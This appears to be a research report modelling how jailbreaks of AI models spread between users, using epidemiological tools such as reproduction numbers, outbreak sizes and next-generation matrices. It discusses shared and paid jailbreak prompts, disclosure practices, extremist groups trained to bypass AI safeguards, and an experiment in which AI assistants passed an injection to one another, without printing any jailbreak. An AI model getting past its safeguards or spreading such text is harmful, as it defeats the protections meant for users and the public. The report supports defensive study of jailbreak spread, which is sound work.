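They found that most of what people shared worked poorly. They altered each prompt in 71 ways and tried the results on nine commercial models. Only 2% of attempts produced harmful content, though some of the alterations may have spoiled prompts that worked in their original form. Success also seldom carried over between companies. Only about 17% of the alterations succeeded more than 2% of the time on several families of models. People who come across a shared jailbreak may therefore often fail to get it working on the model they use.

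Both collections looked mainly at places where people discuss ChatGPT and similar models in English. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) contains 609 prompts drawn from conversations that users of a Korean social chatbot had posted on a Korean forum. Many of these conversations show attempts to get around the chatbot's limits. Neither of the larger collections covered that forum, and there are presumably others like it.

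There is even less evidence on paid jailbreaks. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), a bulletin from a security company, quotes a forum user who said that cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale through channels and bots on the messaging app Telegram. ZeroFox itself saw offers there for several Claude models, without prices, but none for Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. One day after Fable 5's release, someone on another forum gave away a file that supposedly unlocked it. The bulletin doesn't give the number of buyers or confirm that any of the products worked. Sellers have a reason to discourage customers from sharing jailbreaks, so paid jailbreaks might spread less from person to person than free ones, but nobody seems to have measured this.

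### People who find a jailbreak and keep it secret

A jailbreak can't spread if the person who discovers it tells nobody. In July 2026 a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have a universal technique and withheld it. Outsiders can't check the claim without the technique, but if it was true, the jailbreaker's decision prevented an outbreak that might have begun with a large audience.

Better-documented cases show that disclosure rules influence these decisions. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, found a universal jailbreak and reported it privately to xAI in October 2025, with evidence that it could produce instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes two unattractive options for people in this position. They can join a company's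 reward programme, which usually means signing an agreement never to discuss the finding without permission, or publish it on X, as many do.

The authors want developers to offer safer ways to report jailbreaks, and there has been some progress. Anthropic now accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks for Fable 5 without a secrecy agreement. The evaluation organisation Transluce promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to treat universal jailbreaks like other security flaws, which means telling the developer before the public when that is likely to reduce harm.

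Many working jailbreaks may sit in private collections. 0DIN, a company that runs a reward programme for jailbreaks, tested its existing catalogue on Fable 5 in June 2026 and reported that at least 11 entries worked. The company sells tools for finding such weaknesses, so it has an interest in a high count. 0DIN also blames the government's suspension of the model on a viral jailbreak by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, whereas Anthropic attributes the suspension to the report by Amazon researchers.

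The effect of keeping a jailbreak secret depends on who keeps quiet. If nine out of ten discoverers do, there are a tenth as many introductions, but each jailbreak that gets out can spread as far as before. If the people who copy it also keep quiet, as some Discord users asked, each case causes fewer new cases, so the reproduction number falls. A survey of public posts can't measure either effect well, because it contains only the jailbreaks that somebody decided to share.

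### What the records leave out

People also teach each other jailbreaks in private. For a Cambridge study published in July 2026, Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. According to The Decoder, the interviewees said Islamic State liaisons trained commanders to get past AI models' safeguards, using a projector in a room full of selected people. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that factions set up AI teams of five to twenty people and that, according to the study, similar training probably reached other affiliates.

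A survey of forums would miss all of this. This also doesn't fit the idea of a copied text well, because the commanders seem to have learned a general skill. Closing one loophole would end a case that depends on a particular text, but a trained team could look for another loophole.

Provider logs could fill part of the gap, but Piet and colleagues note that privacy restrictions keep researchers from using them. Several people sharing one account would also look like a single case in the logs. Researchers quoted by DW saw people in messaging channels used by extremists exchanging prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

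Failed transmissions leave even fewer traces. If someone sends a jailbreak to five friends and none of them tries it, those failures won't appear on any forum. Jailbreaks that never left a private conversation are missing too, so the recorded ones have probably spread further than the average jailbreak.

None of these sources records who copied from whom, which is the most serious gap for a next-generation matrix. If the same text appears on Reddit on Monday and on Discord on Thursday, the second person may have copied it from the first, or both may have copied it from a private chat the week before. The conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected have the same problem, because an exact copy proves that the user got the text from somewhere, but not where. Researchers can count the posts and users they see, but they have to infer who passed the jailbreak to each new user.

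## Can the reproduction number of a jailbreak be estimated from data?

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an estimate of R for a jailbreak passing between human users. The closest figure is 1.09, which Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated for mentions of prompt injection among AI agents, using a formula that cannot give a value below 1.

Epidemiologists mainly estimate R for an infection by comparing the sizes of separate outbreaks, working back from how fast cases grow, or tracing who infected whom. Each method could in principle work for a jailbreak.

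### Using the size of outbreaks

When R is below 1, the chain of cases that starts from one introduction contains 1/(1 − R) cases on average, counting the first. Rearranging gives

R = 1 − 1/(average chain size).

Each chain has one case that came from outside, and everyone else caught the infection from someone in the chain. R is therefore the share of cases that came from another case, which is 0.5 if chains average two cases and 0.9 if they average ten. The researcher doesn't need to know which case infected which.

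Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity*, applied this to monkeypox in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, where investigators had followed up 209 cases in the early 1980s. The chain sizes gave an R of 0.30, with a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.42, and the traced contacts gave the same estimate and interval.

The closest available data to a set of chain sizes for jailbreaks are the 131 groups of similar texts in the 2023 survey by Shen and colleagues. About 119 small groups averaged 2 accounts each, and 12 larger ones averaged 24. The total is (119 × 2) + (12 × 24) = 526 accounts, or about 4 per group, so R = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Each account that posted a jailbreak would then lead, on average, to 0.75 more accounts posting a version of it.

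This is a rough calculation from published averages, not a result from the survey. Rounding makes little difference, since R would be 0.72 if the small groups averaged 1.5 accounts and 0.78 if they averaged 2.5. Chance matters a little more, because the 12 larger groups contain over half of the accounts. The spread of group sizes suggests a 95% interval of about 0.64 to 0.81, but several other problems could change the estimate by more than that.

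Some people in a group probably invented their version independently or copied it from somewhere the survey didn't cover. The group then contains several chains, and treating it as one makes the estimate of R too high. In the monkeypox data, 19 of the 125 clusters contained more than one person who had caught the virus from an animal. Counting each cluster as a single chain would raise the estimate of R from 0.30 to 0.40. If the average group of jailbreaks had two starting points instead of one, the estimate would be 0.50.

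Unseen posts usually make the estimate too low, because chains look shorter than they are. The estimate can instead be too high if researchers find most of each large chain but miss many small ones entirely. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found that the method works fairly well when investigators see at least 80% of cases. A survey of fourteen sources almost certainly captured less than 80% of the jailbreaks that people shared in 2023.

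The groups also seem to leave out jailbreaks that resembled no others, since the survey found 803 accounts and the groups contain only about 526. If each of the other 277 accounts posted a unique jailbreak, each jailbreak would count as a chain of one, and R would fall to 0.49.

A group of similar texts may not be a chain of transmission. Shen and colleagues linked two jailbreaks if their similarity score was above 0.5. A stricter threshold would probably have split the groups and lowered R, and a looser one would probably have merged them and raised it, even though the actual copying between people would have been the same. Some groups were also still growing when the survey ended. *Real-time monitoring the transmission potential of COVID-19 in Singapore* corrects for this problem in its analysis of cluster sizes by allowing for the possibility that some clusters had not finished growing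 by the cut-off date.

The survey also misses casual holders who never post, but if one of them passes a jailbreak to someone who does post it, the new post still joins the group. The 0.75 is therefore closer to the type reproduction number for sharers than to R for all holders. Shuai and colleagues proved that the type reproduction number is lower than R when R is below 1. So even if 0.75 were exactly right for sharers, R for all holders would be between 0.75 and 1.

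The main problem is that this method, like any calculation from finished cascades, always gives an R below 1, so the estimate of 0.75 is no evidence that R was below 1. A jailbreak that spread with an R of 2 until OpenAI patched it would also leave a group of limited size. The original "Do Anything Now" family may be an example. Thirty-nine accounts posted versions of it over nine months, and Shen and colleagues suggest that it stopped spreading after October 2023 because developers kept patching it.

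### Using the growth rate

A growing outbreak needs a different method. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, showed how to calculate R from the growth rate r and the distribution of generation intervals. If the intervals follow an exponential distribution with mean T, then

R = 1 + rT.

If every interval is exactly T, R is e^(rT), which is the highest value possible for that growth rate and that mean.

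Suppose that the number of new holders doubles every week, so that r is ln 2/7, or 0.099 per day. R then depends on the intervals as follows (the "very variable" column uses a gamma distribution with a standard deviation 1.4 times its mean):

| Mean generation interval | R if intervals are very variable | R if intervals are exponential | R if intervals are all equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
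| 5 days | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 23 days | 2.4 | 3.3 | 9.8 |

Two days is about the interval for neknomination, and five days is an invented value. Twenty-three days is the average delay between forums and prompt-sharing websites in the 2023 survey. That delay suggests that some steps are slow, but it isn't a true generation interval, because a jailbreak may have passed through several people in between. The same growth curve therefore fits both an R of 1.2, which the developer could bring below 1 by preventing about 17% of transmission, and an R of 9.8, which would require preventing 90%.

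For influenza, the uncertainty is much smaller. Cases in American cities grew at a rate of about 0.20 per day early in the 1918 pandemic, and a study of Japanese households found an average interval of 2.85 days between cases. From these, Wallinga and Lipsitch calculated an R of between 1.57 and 1.77 under different assumptions about the shape of the distribution of intervals, and 1.73 using the observed intervals. For online games, Kucharski based a starting assumption about timing on the 24-hour limit that many of them set, but jailbreaks have no deadline for passing them on.

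Researchers could ask holders when they got the jailbreak and when the person they copied had got it. But Britton and Giardina (2014), in *Introduction to statistical inference for infectious diseases*, warn that intervals traced backwards are too short while an outbreak is growing. Most holders at that stage got the jailbreak recently, so a new holder probably copied it from one of them. With exponential intervals, the observed average would be T/(1 + rT), where T is the true average and r is the growth rate. If cases double weekly, a true average of 23 days would appear to be 7 days, and R would appear to be 1.7 instead of 3.3. *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* therefore distinguishes the intrinsic distribution, which describes the expected timing of one case's infectious contacts, from the intervals that occur in an actual outbreak.

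The growth-rate method works well even when cases are missing. If researchers see a constant 5% of new holders, the curve is lower but rises at the same rate. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* shows this for early outbreaks. It also shows that researchers cannot work out the missing share at that stage, so they would know how fast the jailbreak was spreading but not how many people had it.

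The method also doesn't need data on each type of user if every type has the same generation intervals. In that case, ignoring types gives exactly the right R0 for a multitype epidemic, according to a 2014 result by Trapman and colleagues that Britton and Giardina report. Bouros and colleagues showed that if the intervals differ, the link between growth and R also depends on the contacts between groups and on each group's intervals. The intervals probably differ for jailbreaks, because people may read a sharer's forum post for months but a casual holder's message on the day it arrives.

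Growth can also come from outside attention. If a news site reports a jailbreak, thousands of people may look for it in the same week without hearing of it from a holder. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) tries to separate outside attention from spread between users, using posts about the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese AI model. The paper's model follows spread only along the links between accounts and their followers, so it counts posts that people found through an algorithmic feed as outside attention. It also allows for only one surge of outside attention, and therefore attributes an earlier burst of reactions to spread between users. A similar analysis of a jailbreak could give quite different values of R depending on how the modeller separated outside attention from spread between users.

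### Tracing who copied from whom

The most direct method is to follow a sample of holders, find everyone who got the jailbreak from them, and calculate the average number of recipients per holder. If 50 holders pass it to 35 people in total, R is 0.7. The same records could also be used to measure the generation intervals and how unevenly people share. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, for example, the median generation interval was 10 time steps, mainly because of how often the experiment's schedule gave each agent a turn.

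Fifty holders would not be enough to show whether R was above or below 1. If sharing were as uneven as the transmission of monkeypox, the 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 1.1. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 either side of the estimate would take nearly 900 holders. The holders would also have to be typical, not just the people who posted the jailbreak first, and the researchers would have to follow them until they stopped passing it on.

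Tracing who passed something to whom is hard even when people name their contacts in public. Kucharski decided against tracing online games because players nominated friends across several platforms, often by saying their names in videos that a search would not find. People who copy a jailbreak seldom even say where they got it. *Basic stochastic transmission models and their inference* (2018) concludes that R0 cannot be estimated without further assumptions when researchers can see who is infected but not the network connecting them. One reason is that infected people tend to have more contacts than average.

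Suppose a new holder had read three posts about the jailbreak. A researcher could credit the latest post, or give each post a third of the credit. If all three authors are in the data, this choice doesn't change the overall average, because the new holder counts once either way. But if one author is a sharer and the other two are casual holders, the choice changes the entries of the next-generation matrix.

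### Why a full matrix needs much more data

A next-generation matrix with two types of user has four entries to estimate, and one with five types has 25. With a single type, the final-size equation gives R as −ln(1 − z)/z, where z is the share of susceptible users who eventually get the jailbreak. Even this requires knowing how many users are susceptible, meaning that they would want the jailbreak. If 700 users eventually get it, R is 1.50 if 1,200 were susceptible and 1.03 if 12,000 were.

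The problem gets worse with several types because the number of unknown rates grows faster than the number of observations. Britton and Giardina count k² + k unknown rates for k types (k² for transmission and k for recovery), but only k final shares to estimate them from. With two types, there are six unknowns and two observations. The final shares show which types catch the infection easily but not which types spread it, so they don't even determine R0.

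Following each group over time provides more information, but less than it seems to. Once the mix of cases has settled, the counts for two groups reveal only how fast cases are growing and what share each group has. Many matrices fit those two numbers. Here is the worked example of casual holders and sharers beside an invented alternative:

| | Worked example: one casual holder causes | Worked example: one sharer causes | Alternative: one casual holder causes | Alternative: one sharer causes |
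|---|---|---|---|---|
| New casual holders | 0.3 | 8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| New sharers | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.096 | 0 |

In both matrices, R is 1.04 and sharers settle at 8.5% of new holders, so the counts would look identical. However, the developer could stop the spread by protecting one sharer in fifteen in the worked example, but would need to protect about three in ten in the alternative.

*A two-stage approach for estimating the parameters of an age-group epidemic model* (2017) gives a condition under which case counts over time determine the matrix. The condition fails if the groups' counts stay in fixed proportion. The first few generations, before the proportions settle, are therefore the most informative, but they also have the fewest cases to count. In *Transmission matrix parameter estimation of COVID-19 evolution with age compartments*, the researchers could not recover the full matrix for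 three age groups even from simulated data, for which they knew the right answer, and had to use a simpler form.

Researchers who need a matrix often fill the gaps with assumptions. Jung, Endo and colleagues (2021), in *Projecting a second wave of COVID-19 in Japan*, built a two-by-two matrix for high-risk and low-risk settings in Tokyo without observing any transmission between the two:

1. They measured the growth rate and converted it into an R of 1.78, using published generation intervals.
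2. They took a figure for how unevenly people transmit the virus from earlier research, and used it to divide cases into a low-risk group causing about 0.08 new cases each and a high-risk group causing about 7.
3. They assumed that the high-risk group made up 1% of the population and that contacts between the groups were symmetrical.
4. They solved for the four entries that fitted all of this.

In the resulting matrix, a high-risk case causes 6.09 low-risk and 1.56 high-risk cases, while a low-risk case causes 0.02 low-risk and 0.06 high-risk cases. The Tokyo case counts supplied only the overall growth. The differences between the four entries came from the other steps, and Jung and colleagues say their account of the two groups is "not directly based on empirical data".

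The exercise was still useful because its main conclusion held up under different assumptions. Halving transmission from high-risk cases would bring R just below 1, but smaller cuts would not. Predicting what people would do was harder. After the state of emergency ended, cases in Tokyo followed the projection for a return to normal until about mid-July, but cases in Osaka exceeded every projection.

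Researchers could build a matrix for a jailbreak in the same way, but they would have to assume more of the inputs because they lack the published estimates of generation intervals and uneven transmission that COVID-19 researchers had. The symmetry assumption also fails for jailbreaks, because a sharer's post can reach thousands of readers who never send anything back.

Researchers can also bound R0 without estimating the individual entries, using only the total number of new cases that each type causes. *Bounds on R0 and final epidemic size* (Bizzotto, Ball and Britton, 2026) shows that R0 must lie between the smallest total and the largest. This helps when the types are similar, but in the worked example a casual holder causes 0.35 new holders and a sharer 8.5, so R could be anywhere between those two numbers. The paper also gives a tighter lower bound for symmetrical contacts. Wrongly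 applying it here, with sharers as 5% of users, would put R at 1.93 or more, although the true value is 1.04.

### What a developer could learn from its own logs

A developer can see whether a jailbreak worked and for which account, which no forum survey can show. After identifying a jailbreak, the developer could search past conversations for the same exploit with different payloads and record when each account first got it to work. Those dates would give the number of new users of the jailbreak each week, and from that the growth rate. A sustained rise in that number would show that R was above 1, whatever the generation interval, provided that the rise came from users copying the jailbreak from each other and not from publicity.

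The developer would need to search the whole period with the same method. If it relied on what its monitoring had flagged at the time, and the monitoring was improving, it would find more holders each week even if the true number stayed constant.

The developer could also use its logs to measure how long each account kept using the jailbreak and to count the people who tried it and failed. The wording might help separate copies from independent inventions, since a long passage that matches a public post word for word almost certainly came from that post or a copy of it. If the developer found 400 holders and judged that 100 of them had not copied anyone, the outbreak-size method would give an R of 0.75, though its estimate still could never exceed 1.

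Piet and colleagues simulated demand for jailbreaks by assuming that novices choose jailbreaks in proportion to each one's net votes on a sharing website, while experienced users choose those gaining votes fastest. A developer could use the logs to compare these assumptions with what each type of user actually chose.

But the copying happens elsewhere. If twenty accounts start using the same text on the same day, they may belong to twenty readers of one forum post, to members of a private chat who passed it to one another, or to one person with twenty accounts. These cases would give very different next-generation matrices. Multiple accounts can also distort the growth rate if the number per person changes. If each person uses about three accounts throughout, the count of accounts is about three times the number of people but grows at the same rate. If the developer starts closing accounts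 and people open new ones, the replacements can be mistaken for a surge of new holders.

Some holders of a jailbreak leave no trace, because they save it and never use it, or pass it on without trying it again. Others use it on a different company's model. The second developer then sees a new introduction, while the first sees a user who seems to have lost interest. Pooling the logs would help, but companies are unlikely to share users' conversations. She, Paré and Hale (2023) faced a similar difficulty with health data in *Distributed Reproduction Numbers of Networked Epidemics*. They proposed a separate reproduction number for each community, which is above 1 exactly when infections there are increasing, but have demonstrated it only on synthetic data. This number also includes infections that arrive from other communities, so a developer could calculate a value above 1 for its own users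 even if nearly all of them had picked up the jailbreak from users of another model.

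## How do differences between users change the answer?

A next-generation matrix can separate sharers from casual holders, but it averages over the users within each type. It also assumes that holders spread the jailbreak independently of one another and that users behave the same way however far it has spread. Adding types fixes some of the problems these simplifications cause with real users, but others require a different model.

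### Luck and unevenness within a type

*Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith and colleagues, 2005) gives each infected person their own expected number of new cases. These expected numbers follow a gamma distribution with mean R, and chance then determines how many people each case infects. The dispersion parameter, k, measures how unevenly people transmit, and a small k means a few cases cause most of the spread. According to *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a small k is roughly the share of cases responsible for 80% of new infections. That paper gives values of about 0.1 for the original COVID-19 virus, 0.16 for SARS and 0.26 for MERS.

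The threshold is at R = 1 whatever the value of k, but k affects the chance that an outbreak gets started. Let q be the chance that a chain started by one case dies out. If that case causes n new ones, all n of their chains must die out too, which has probability qⁿ. Averaging over the possible values of n gives

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k).

One solution is always q = 1. When R is above 1 there is also a smaller solution, and that is the true probability. If everyone has the same expected number of new cases, the actual numbers follow a Poisson distribution and the equation becomes q = e^(−R(1 − q)). For a jailbreak with R = 1.5, the solutions are:

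| Dispersion | Holders who pass it to nobody | Chance that the chain dies out | Average new holders in the tenth generation, if the chain survives that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 22% | 42% | 99 |
| k = 1 | 40% | 67% | 171 |
| k = 0.1 | 76% | 93% | about 830 |

In every row, the tenth generation averages 58 new holders when we include the chains that die out. The same R can therefore mean that most jailbreaks spread modestly or that a few spread enormously. With k = 0.1, it takes about ten separate introductions to have an even chance that at least one takes off.

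Allen, Boudreau and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting the diversity of early epidemic spread on networks*, criticise forecasters for often treating an epidemic as certain whenever R0 is above 1. They found that the randomness of transmission makes the early course of an outbreak harder to infer than differences in people's contacts do. Even with a perfect matrix, a developer therefore could not know whether a particular jailbreak will spread widely.

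*Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* points out that uneven transmission can produce large outbreaks even when R0 is below 1. At R = 0.8, chains average five cases whatever the value of k, but the standard deviation of their size is 10 for Poisson transmission and 30 for k = 0.1. *Beyond R0* (Hébert-Dufresne, Althouse and colleagues, 2020) showed that predictions of outbreak size for a new disease range very widely until researchers have data on this unevenness.

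More types help only if somebody can tell them apart. In a review of how to model this variation, Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and Getz note that the superspreaders of the 2003 SARS outbreak shared no obvious attributes that would have identified them in advance. People who share jailbreaks are easier to recognise because they post, but a type labelled "sharers" still includes both people whose posts many users copy and people whose posts few users read.

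In the illustrative matrix, where R is 1.04, a chain that starts with a sharer takes off about 12% of the time if transmission within each type is Poisson. If sharers instead have a k of 0.1, the chance falls to about 1%. The matrix is the same in both cases, so calculating these chances requires a branching process, a model in which each case independently produces a random number of new cases.

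Nobody has measured k for a jailbreak. It could well be small, since about half of the infected AI assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* did not infect any others, and a few persistent accounts stood out in the 2023 survey of shared jailbreaks.

### Networks with a few enormous hubs

If the best-connected people are also the most likely to catch an infection, they raise R. Under the earlier rule for contacts, a new case has, on average, the mean number of contacts plus the variance divided by the mean. On some networks the variance keeps growing as the network grows, so a large enough network can sustain even a barely contagious infection.

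In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001) tried to explain why many of the 814 computer viruses in their records survived for months while infecting only a tiny fraction of computers. The usual theory could explain this only if every one of those viruses were barely above the threshold for spreading, which is very unlikely.

The two physicists simulated infections on networks whose members had six links on average. Members with ten times as many links as others were about a thousand times rarer. Infected members could recover and catch the virus again. The spreading rate λ is the rate of infection along a link divided by the rate of recovery. If everyone had exactly six links, the standard approximation would put the threshold at λ = 1/6, or about 0.17. In the uneven networks, they found no threshold.

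However, the threshold disappears slowly. Under the same approximation, it is about 0.07 if the best-connected member has 300 links, 0.036 with 30,000 and 0.024 with three million. Every real network has a best-connected member, so under this approximation its threshold stays above zero. *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks* also recovers the ordinary threshold when members with very many links are rare enough.

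An infection that persists may still be very rare. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's approximate formula for the infected share is 2e^(−1/(3λ)), where λ is the spreading rate. The share is about 7% at λ = 0.1 and 0.25% at λ = 0.05. So even without a threshold, a weak jailbreak would reach few people.

In virus models where links run both ways, a person with many links is likely both to catch the virus and to pass it on. On a forum, someone can have 50,000 readers and read almost nobody. If people with large audiences were no more likely than others to pick up a jailbreak, R would depend only on the average audience size, not its variance. Sharers probably do read more about jailbreaks than most people, so R is likely to lie between these two cases.

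Adding more types to the model can account for this if the types separate users by how much they read as well as by how many readers they have. The Digg study treated every user as a separate type, which is the limit of this approach. Followers on Digg were distributed even more unevenly than in the physicists' simulations, but the threshold was still above zero.

### One post with a huge audience

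Suppose 999 of 1,000 holders each pass a jailbreak to 0.5 people on average, and the remaining one writes a post that creates 1,000 new holders. R, the average across all 1,000, is about 1.5. About 90% of random samples of 100 holders would miss the post's author and give an R of about 0.5, while the rest would give about 10.5.

An R of 1.5 would be right if one in every thousand new holders had a fresh audience of that size. The popular post would lead to 1,000 holders directly and about 2,000 in total, including those reached through later sharing. Two of those 2,000 would write similarly popular posts, so the number of holders would keep growing.

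But popular authors may share much of their audience. As on Digg, a second post would then reach mostly people who had already seen the first, and the jailbreak would gain about 2,000 holders once and then fade. Adding a type for popular authors doesn't solve this, because the matrix gives each of them a new audience. A better approach would be to treat the big post as an introduction from outside, count the people who got the jailbreak from it, and estimate R from what those people do next, which gives 0.5 in this example.

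### People who go looking for a jailbreak

Many users look for ways past a refusal, whereas people rarely try to catch a disease. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults in mid-2024 who used chatbots at least once a week. About a quarter (231 people) said they had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had intentionally refused, and half of those had tried several times. Their motives were divided about equally between entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and wanting specific information.

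That definition of jailbreaking is broad enough to include anyone who argued with the chatbot or reworded a question, such as a respondent who wanted a gory scene for a book they were writing. By comparison, the seven best-known jailbreaks in the WildChat conversations came from only 0.6% of IP addresses. So the group that would keep a shared jailbreak could be anywhere from under 1% of users to perhaps a quarter.

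R depends less on the share of all users who want a jailbreak than on the share among the people each holder reaches. If 1% of all users want one, a message to 50 random users reaches an average of 0.5 interested people, while a post read by 50 members of a jailbreak forum might reach 30. Treating forum members and other interested users as separate types, each with its own row in the matrix, accounts for this difference. People who would never use a jailbreak can be left out.

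Demographic groups would probably make poor user types for the matrix. In Grosse and Ebert's regression, neither gender, age nor self-rated skill with chatbots reliably predicted who had tried to get past a refusal, although men made up 73% of the people in the survey who had tried and 57% of the whole sample. The forums people read are probably a better guide.

Active searching causes a deeper problem because new holders are limited by the number of searchers rather than the number of posts. Suppose 30 people a week search for a jailbreak and any working post satisfies them. One post creates 30 new holders a week, and ten posts also create 30 in total, or three each. The number of holders grows by the same amount every week instead of multiplying, and R per post falls from week to week even though people haven't become immune and the supply of searchers hasn't run out.

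No choice of user types fixes this, because in the matrix, doubling the number of cases always doubles the number of new cases they cause. A better model would start from the number of people searching and the chance that they find a working copy. For example, removing nine of the ten posts would prevent no new cases if searchers could still find the tenth.

Interest can also change as a jailbreak spreads. News coverage may lead more people to look for it, and sharers who fear detection may stop sharing it. The matrix can still describe the early spread, but a forecast requires a model in which behaviour depends on how many people already have the jailbreak or have heard of it.

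### Several accounts and hidden holders

The earlier example of a holder who uses four accounts in turn and passes the jailbreak to two people gave an R of 1.25 per account, compared with 2 per person. Two types are enough to recover the right number. Let one type be users' first accounts and the other be replacements. If every account, whether first or replacement, leads on average to 0.5 first accounts of new users and 0.75 replacements, the type reproduction number for first accounts is

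0.5 + (0.5 × 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 2.

This requires the developer to recognise a replacement. If it can't, the matrix is still correct, but nobody can estimate its entries.

Users who hide that they have the jailbreak create a similar difficulty. Researchers could treat visible and hidden holders as two types and calculate the type reproduction number for visible holders. But the formula in *Structure of epidemic models* works only if hidden holders can't keep the jailbreak spreading by themselves. If they can, it can spread in private whatever happens on public forums.

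Missing holders also distort estimates of k. The people easiest to miss are those who copy a jailbreak and pass it to nobody, and without them transmission looks more even than it is. In *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology*, leaving out the cases at the ends of chains made estimates of k about ten times as high, and MERS, Ebola and influenza no longer appeared to spread unusually unevenly. A survey that finds only people who post jailbreaks would overestimate k for the same reason.

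### Needing more than one endorsement

Some users may want to hear from several people before they try a jailbreak. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call a contagion complex if people need contact with at least two different sources before they adopt it. A cold isn't a complex contagion because, although catching one may take several exposures, they can all come from the same person.

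Two of the proposed reasons for complex contagion could apply to jailbreaks. One is credibility, since a stranger's claim that a jailbreak works is more believable when others confirm it. The other is legitimacy, since people may hesitate to do something that could get their account banned until they see others doing it.

If every user needs to get the jailbreak from two others before using it, R0 is zero, because one user alone can't pass it on and every entry of the matrix is zero. The jailbreak can still spread if enough people have it at the start. For example, suppose that in each round every user checks with ten random users and uses the jailbreak in the next round if at least two of them are using it now. The jailbreak then spreads if more than about 2.5% of users have it at the start. If 1% have it, the share falls to 0.4% in the next round, and the jailbreak disappears. If 3% have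 it, the share rises to 3.5% and then 4.5%.

*Universal behavior in a generalized model of contagion* calls this a critical mass model. Its outcome depends on how many people start with the jailbreak, so R alone can't predict it. The paper also describes an intermediate class, in which the critical mass falls to zero as the contagion becomes easier to catch.

Sometimes one recommendation is enough for a user to adopt a jailbreak, but a second makes adoption more likely. Adding more types of case to the matrix can account for this. *A multi-type branching process method for modelling complex contagion on clustered networks* (Keating, Gleeson and O'Sullivan, 2021) treats small groups of friends, rather than individuals, as the cases. In a triangle of three friends, one type of case has one friend who has just adopted the jailbreak and two who haven't adopted it. Another type has one friend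 who has just adopted it, one who adopted it earlier and one who hasn't. The model can then give that last friend a higher chance of adopting the jailbreak, because two people have now recommended it.

In one of the networks studied, everyone belongs to three separate triangles and so has six friends. A triangle of the first type has one new holder of the jailbreak. If each of the holder's two friends in the triangle adopts it with probability 0.18 (an illustrative value), the triangle produces an average of 2 × 0.18 × 2 = 0.72 new triangles of the first type, because each friend belongs to two other triangles. With probability 2 × 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.30, exactly one of the two friends adopts, and the triangle becomes the second type, with one friend left. If that friend then adopts with probability 0.59, each triangle of the second type produces an average of 2 × 0.59 = 1.18 new triangles of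 the first type. The dominant eigenvalue of the resulting next-generation matrix is 1.05.

The table compares this with a network in which everyone also has six friends, but none of those friends know each other. Each new holder in that network has five friends left to persuade, so R is 5 × 0.18 = 0.90.

| Chance of adopting after a second friend does | R without triangles | R with triangles |
|---|---|---|
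| 0% | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 18% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 59% | 0.90 | 1.05 |

Close-knit groups slow the spread when a second recommendation adds little, as on Digg, and help it when the second recommendation is much more persuasive. Keating and colleagues found the same reversal across a range of values. Their method requires that a recommendation from a single source sometimes be enough to persuade a user, because otherwise the dominant eigenvalue is zero.

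Centola and Macy also concluded that one acquaintance can carry news into a new group, but a complex contagion needs a wide bridge, meaning several ties between the same two groups. Such a contagion would spread better through tight communities than through chance encounters. However, *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) found that ties between distant groups do speed up the spread if people occasionally adopt something with less support than they usually need.

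Jailbreaks probably need less reinforcement than protests or risky migrations, because a curious user can test one in a minute. Websites can also show many endorsements at once, so a listing with 200 upvotes may persuade someone who knows nobody else who has the jailbreak. A jailbreak could therefore need several endorsements when it first appears, then spread from a single page once it has them. Researchers could use dated votes and downloads to help test this, but nobody seems to have done so.

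### An outbreak in one community

Even if the reproduction number for all users is below 1, a jailbreak can be spreading rapidly in one place. She and colleagues calculate a community's reproduction number by adding up the infections that arrive from every community, including itself, and comparing them with the number of cases it already has. Written in terms of case counts, and assuming that people keep the jailbreak equally long everywhere, the formula is

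Rᵢ = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ × (cases in community j)/(cases in community i),

where Kᵢⱼ is the number of new cases in community i that one case in community j causes at current levels of susceptibility.

A jailbreak might have 1,000 holders on a large forum and 10 in a private chat. Each forum holder creates 0.8 new holders on the forum and 0.03 in the chat. Each chat holder creates 0.5 new holders in the chat and 0.1 on the forum. The dominant eigenvalue is 0.81, which is below 1, so the jailbreak is dying out overall. But the chat's own reproduction number, which includes new chat holders created by the forum, is 0.5 + 0.03 × 1,000/10 = 3.5. If these rates stay constant, the chat grows from 10 holders to about 35 before it starts to decline, while the forum falls from 1,000 to about 585.

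She and colleagues give a larger example with ten simulated communities. The reproduction number for the whole network stays below 1, yet the infected share rises at first in several communities. In another simulation, the network's reproduction number stays above 1 until about the twentieth time step, although infections in most communities have already started to fall by then.

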